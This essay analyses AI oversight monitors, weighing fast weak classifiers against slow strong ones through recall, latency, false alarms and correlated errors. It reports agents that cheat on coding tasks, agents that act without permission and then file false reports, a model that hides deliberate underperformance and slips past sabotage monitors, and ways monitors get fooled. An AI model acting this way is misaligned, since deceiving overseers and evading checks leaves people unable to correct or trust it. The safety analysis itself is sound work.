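An agent that investigates network logs to infer intent may find what a quick check would miss, but it prevents harm only if someone can act on the finding in time. A small classifier that misses more can therefore prevent more harm than a large model whose result arrives half an hour later.

### Counting the harm prevented

The harm a monitor prevents is a product of four quantities:

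harm prevented per action = base rate × recall × share of catches made in time × size of the harm

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. A fast monitor with 80% recall checks every action before it runs, so on average it stops 8 of the harmful ones. A slow monitor with 95% recall detects 9.5 on average, but it finishes in time for only 40% of them, so it stops 3.8. Detecting the other 5.7 afterwards helps with the cleanup but doesn't prevent the damage.

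The fast monitor's recall could be much lower and it would still prevent more harms than the slow one, as long as it stayed above 38%. The slow monitor would prevent more if it were in time for over 84% of the harms.

Running both monitors stops 8.76 harms if their errors are independent. The slow monitor catches 95% of the 2 harms that the fast one misses, and it catches 40% of those early enough to stop them. The total is lower if the monitors tend to miss the same harms, and falls to 8.6 at worst, when the fast monitor misses every harm that the slow one misses.

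In this example, how quickly the missed harms do damage matters more than shared blind spots. If both do their damage immediately, the slow monitor adds nothing and the total stays at 8. If both take days, the total rises to 9.9. A slow monitor therefore adds most when it checks for harm that builds up over many steps, which a fast check of single actions is also likely to miss.

### What false alarms and waiting subtract

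Preventing harm has costs of its own:

net value = harm prevented − cost of false alarms − cost of waiting − cost of computing

With a 0.4% false positive rate, the fast monitor flags about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions along with the 8 harmful ones, so one flag in six is right. If each harm would cost $1,000, the monitor prevents $8,000 of harm. The false alarms cost $40 if each one costs $1, because the agent quickly finds another route. Waiting half a second per action adds up to 83 minutes, or about $42 if someone who earns $30 an hour waits for the agent. Computing costs $5 at 0.05 cents per check. The total is $87, so the monitor would be worth running even if each harm cost only $11.

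The result depends heavily on how the system responds to a flag. If each false alarm stops an overnight run until morning and wastes $200 of work, the 40 false alarms cost $8,000 and cancel the whole benefit.

OpenAI uses a similar calculation for its automated code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the value of a comment as

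chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a flag costs $1 and a false alarm does $5 of damage. If one flag in six is right, a correct flag has to save at least $31 to make flagging worthwhile. If half of the flags are right, it has to save at least $7. A correct flag may still not be worth raising. The paper's example is a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

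Under the same rule, a monitor should be much more sensitive when a mistake would be expensive. If an action would cause $1,000 of damage, a flag with a 1% chance of being right is still worth about $4. OpenAI also accepts more false alarms from the checks it uses to train coding models than from the reviewer it gives to developers, because false alarms during training don't make developers lose trust in the tool. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single reviewer used for both jobs could fail at both.

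### Why judging can take less skill than acting

A weak monitor can have useful recall only if judging an action is easier than choosing it. This is plausible for code, because an agent may have to search widely for a change that works, while a reviewer only has to find one case where the change fails. The Simplex architecture relies on a similar difference in difficulty, since its simple controller only has to keep the machine recoverable.

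Trębacz and colleagues varied the reviewer's computing budget and found that the reviewer could catch a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the coding agent had used. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But as the budget shrank, recall dropped faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test included only bugs that an earlier automated reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't measure recall on bugs that such reviewers tend to miss.

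*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar advantage in difficult mathematics. Three models checked the steps of their own solutions and consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. This is a low bar, because accepting every step would make the two shares equal. The advantage also isn't universal, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work by West and colleagues on tasks where models are better at producing answers than at verifying them.

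In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then judge one another's answers. This let them separate the effect of the monitor's ability from that of the model it checks. Errors by strong models were harder to detect than errors by weak ones. A monitor's recall measured on last year's agent may therefore overstate its recall on this year's stronger one.

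Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, but not on every problem. A 7-billion-parameter model could replace GPT-4o as the judge with no loss in performance when the solver was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard. Neither judge helped much in those cases, so this is only weak evidence for using small monitors.

Sometimes the monitor lacks information rather than ability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested whether language models notice when an assistant gives one customer another customer's data. The measure of accuracy averages the share of leaks caught and the share of harmless replies allowed, so guessing scores 50%. For any monitor that reads a single transcript,

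best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different leaking and harmless replies look. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.5, even the best possible monitor can't score above 75%.

In the easiest cases, with a TV of 1, the leaked value was the wrong kind, as in "your delivery address is O+". A 20-line program that checked each value against a list scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. The more capable models did no better, though the sample is too small to be sure. When Xu told the models to check whether the value was the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

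In the hardest cases, the leaked value was as plausible as the customer's own. Models that imagined how the reply would look with different data from other customers scored 50.4%. When the software ran the request again with different data and told the models to compare the replies, they scored 90.0%. More reasoning couldn't make up for the missing information. The models Xu tested were fairly old, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest, so newer ones may need less prompting in the easy cases, but the limit in the formula applies to any model.

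### Weak monitors of strong agents

*CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's paper on agents that cheat at coding tasks, found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a far more capable reasoning model by reading its chain of thought. Even GPT-4o-mini, a still weaker programmer, caught some of the cheating. The monitor didn't have to solve the coding task when the agent had written down its plan to cheat.

A weak monitor can also compensate by reasoning for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor got better at detecting a strong agent's misbehavior when given more compute, and that the extra compute helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. But a small model that reasons for 20 seconds is no longer fast. Its low price makes it attractive for reviewing actions afterward, but if each action has to wait for the check, the monitor may have to stop before the extra reasoning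 improves detection.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to deceive or escape and another tries to prevent it. In the game closest to monitoring an agent, a model hides a flaw in a program and the monitor has to find it. The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess:

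monitor's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating in that game minus the monitor's. The monitor wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 9% of the time when the gap is 400 points.

Engels and colleagues then projected how often a trusted model would succeed in overseeing one with a general rating 400 points higher, if necessary through a chain of increasingly capable models. Even with the best number of steps, the rate was 10.0% for hidden flaws, 13.5% for the party game Mafia and 9.4% for a simulated escape. It was 51.7% for debate, in which a judge hears two models argue opposite sides. More capable judges did better in debate, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

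These rates come from lines fitted to the games and assume an opponent that is always trying to win, so they are a poor guide to how often a monitor catches an ordinary agent's mistakes. The actual game results for hidden flaws were less bleak, since even the strongest models didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest monitors. More capable models won more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended. A working flaw was no more likely to get past the monitor when a stronger model had written it.

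According to the projections, doubling a monitor's ability may help a lot on one task and very little on another, so a developer has to measure recall on the actions the agent will take.

### When monitors miss the same cases

Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches some of what the first one misses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two answers. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, they provide about as much evidence as

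*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Buying from different companies didn't solve the problem.

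The errors of a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, which suggests that a weak monitor could be a useful second opinion because it makes different mistakes. Low correlation alone doesn't make a monitor useful, though, because random guesses would also have errors unrelated to anyone else's, and the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. On general questions, a vote of six frontier models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On safety questions, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%, a difference of about ten of the 300 questions.

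*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two fast models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models as judges of essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. The fast models return only a probability for each permitted answer. The language models cost at least 16 times as much and took at least five times as long, yet each fast model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The paper's findings on shared errors are less encouraging.

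The language models were poor at correcting the fast models, though. When Jev was most confident and wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. A cascade from a fast model to one of these language models was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. More expensive language models didn't improve on that.

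The two studies reached different conclusions about whether small and large models fail on the same questions, probably in part because they used different tasks. Many of Rao and Callison-Burch's questions require a rating, such as how well written an essay is. Models may all rate more strictly than the people who supplied the correct ratings, which makes them appear wrong on the same questions. Neither study covers agents' actions, so a developer can't assume either result applies to a monitor that looks for dangerous commands.

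A monitor can also share the agent's errors. If both mistake a live server for a test machine, the agent will delete its data and the monitor will approve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models give higher ratings to models that tend to make mistakes similar to their own. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the same questions the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The bias remained after controlling for accuracy. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

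*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even strong judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer.

OpenAI's code reviewer and coding agent are the same model given different tasks. Developers revised their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the agent, compared with 53% on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer still works about as well on the agent's code. But these percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't reflect errors that both the reviewer and the agent miss.

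In the worked example, shared errors made little difference because the slow monitor was usually late anyway. They matter more if both monitors block actions. With independent errors, the two together would miss an average of 0.1 of the 10 harmful actions. If the fast monitor also missed everything the slow one missed, they would miss an average of 0.5.

### What happens after a flag

Stopping a harmful action doesn't always prevent the harm, because the agent may try again. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this by restarting agents just before steps at which they had earlier done something unauthorized. When the team's activation probe flagged a step, the agent rewrote it with its internal state adjusted. On Gemma-4, rewriting a single step reduced violations at that step from 41% to 5.5%, but 70% of the prevented violations happened anyway within the next six turns.

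Checking every action with the probe worked much better. It cut the share of runs that eventually included a violation from 68% to 15% for Gemma-4, but only from 77% to 63% for gpt-oss. A monitor fast enough to check every action can therefore prevent harm that an occasional, more careful check would only delay.

The researchers set the probe to flag about 10% of authorized critical actions, a very high false positive rate. The agent still completed most of its legitimate work because it usually tried again after a flag instead of ending the task. On Gemma-4, completion of authorized tasks fell from 100% to 94%. The researchers then had the software rewrite the step at the first flag and ask an approver about any later flags. Completion then returned to 100%, and violations fell from 70% to 9%.

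That approver was simulated and always applied the correct rule. A language model in the same role blocked legitimate work when it had to deny every unclear request. When it could pass unclear requests to a person, it kept the full benefit, and the person saw about 25% of the requests. The researchers tested this version only on recorded requests, not in live runs.

The fast probe prevented about as many violations as the much slower reasoning monitor when Fayyazi and colleagues set the reasoning monitor to the probe's false positive rate. Only the probe succeeded in 16 cases and only the reasoning monitor in 20, a difference that could easily be chance. But the probe had been trained on labeled examples of very similar tasks, and the reasoning monitor had not.

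An agent that has already caused harm can also mislead a late review with a false report. In 1,081 runs, agents went ahead with something they had seen was not allowed. Some then asked for permission as if they hadn't acted yet, and when the answer was no, reported that they had been unable to finish. After such a request, 70% of the final reports were false, compared with 8% when there was no such request. A reviewer who reads only the agent's report would often conclude that the approval process had worked.

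### Agents that reveal less

A monitor's recall can drop when the agent has an incentive to satisfy it. Training an agent against its monitor can teach it to conceal misbehavior, and instructions can have a similar effect. In some of Fayyazi and colleagues' runs, the agent was told to keep permissions out of its reasoning. The probe then predicted false reports better than a monitor that read the reasoning, scoring 0.81 against 0.65 (guessing scores 0.5). Nobody has tested this probe on agents trained to evade it.

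If agents write down less of their reasoning, weak monitors will probably be affected most, because a plainly stated plan takes little skill to judge. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) noted that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the change in monitorability as "a substantial decrease".

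Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. In those tests, Astra could hide that it was deliberately underperforming, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra seems to behave better than Sol in ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol did.

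The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehavior the monitor catches. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of them, while Astra received 40 flags. If the monitor still caught 80% of misbehavior, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If it caught only 50%, Astra misbehaved 80 times, and most of the apparent improvement came from the monitor missing more. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved, but the number of flags alone can't establish it. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

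### When a better monitor is worth the wait

Stronger models usually make better monitors. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested models for Auto-review and found that more powerful ones were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. They published no figures for the difference. OpenAI later found the same pattern in its training monitors.

In the worked example, the fast monitor prevents more harm only because the slow one is often late. If the agent can wait for the slow monitor to check each action, that monitor stops 9.5 harms instead of 3.8. If each check takes 3 seconds, compared with half a second for the fast monitor, the extra waiting over 10,000 actions comes to almost seven hours, or $208 at $30 an hour. The slow monitor would then prevent 1.5 more harms than the fast one, at about $139 each before any extra computing cost. That makes it the better choice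 if each harm would cost $1,000.

But this holds only if people leave the slower monitor on. With the recall rates in this example, a fast monitor that users always leave on prevents more harm than a slow one that they switch off in more than about 16% of sessions.

A weaker monitor makes most sense where waiting is impossible or too annoying, or where so many actions need checking that a strong model would cost too much. When only a few irreversible actions need checking each day, there is little reason to use the weaker monitor alone.

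### What the monitor replaces

The benefit also depends on what protected the user before. In the table, the fast monitor from the worked example replaces each earlier arrangement.

| Earlier arrangement | Harms stopped before, of 10 | Harms the fast monitor stops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Habitual clicking, 13.6% recall | 1.4 | 8 | +6.6 |
| Careful review, 75.8% recall | 7.6 | 8 | +0.4 |
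| Expert review, 95% recall (assumed) | 9.5 | 8 | −1.5 |

Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the best result in the office experiment was 75.8%. Auto mode's 17% miss rate would put it slightly ahead of the fast monitor in this table, although both figures depend on the test cases.

People can rarely review every action carefully. At 33 seconds per decision, a person could review fewer than 900 of the 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day. If those were a random sample, the reviewer would catch fewer than one of the 10 harms on average. Replacing careful review with a weak monitor is therefore dangerous mainly where people now examine a small number of important actions.

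### False confidence and wider access

The most serious objection to weak monitors is that people who trust them may stop paying attention or let the agent do more. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on the code reviewer "a serious risk", because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Adding autonomy can cancel the benefit:

total harm = harm without a monitor × (1 − recall) × growth in the number of actions × growth in the size of each harm

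With 80% recall, the agent can take five times as many actions before total harm returns to its earlier level. If the agent also gets access to more valuable systems and each harm becomes three times as large, the limit falls to about 1.7 times as many actions. With 50% recall and the same new access, total harm is higher even if the number of actions stays the same. The monitor can still be worthwhile when total harm rises, because the agent may do five times as much useful work. But one very large loss can ruin a company even if the average loss per task has fallen.

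Giving an agent wider access can also lower the monitor's recall. Partnership on AI recommends stronger checks for agents that choose their own tools or remember earlier sessions, because their failures are more likely to be subtle or to spread from one step to the next. A monitor tested on short tasks with a few fixed tools may miss more of these failures.

OpenAI uses its monitor, Auto-review, to allow more autonomy. Auto-review has made the company more confident about running long tasks without a person watching, and by April 2026 it accounted for most of the tokens its staff used in the Codex desktop app. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee security, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

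Some evidence suggests that people don't always offset the safety a monitor adds. Since OpenAI introduced its code reviewer, fewer accepted changes have needed a later bug fix, according to Trębacz and colleagues. They give no numbers, and the coding models improved during the same period.

Agreement among several judges can also create false confidence. Two frontier models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's benchmark. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a model could score well without detecting a leak. Correcting the error invalidated three of the study's findings.

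The damage from false confidence depends on the monitor's recall. Suppose a careful person who stops 7.6 of 10 harms gets help from the fast monitor. If the person stays careful and their errors are independent, together they stop 9.5. If the person relaxes completely and catches only 13.6% of harms, they still stop 8.3 together, more than the careful person stopped alone. With a monitor that has 60% recall, the same loss of attention reduces the total to 6.5. The monitor needs a recall of about 72% to make up for that loss. A developer should therefore measure recall with planted harmful actions before telling reviewers that they can relax, and again whenever the agent gets new tools or a new model.
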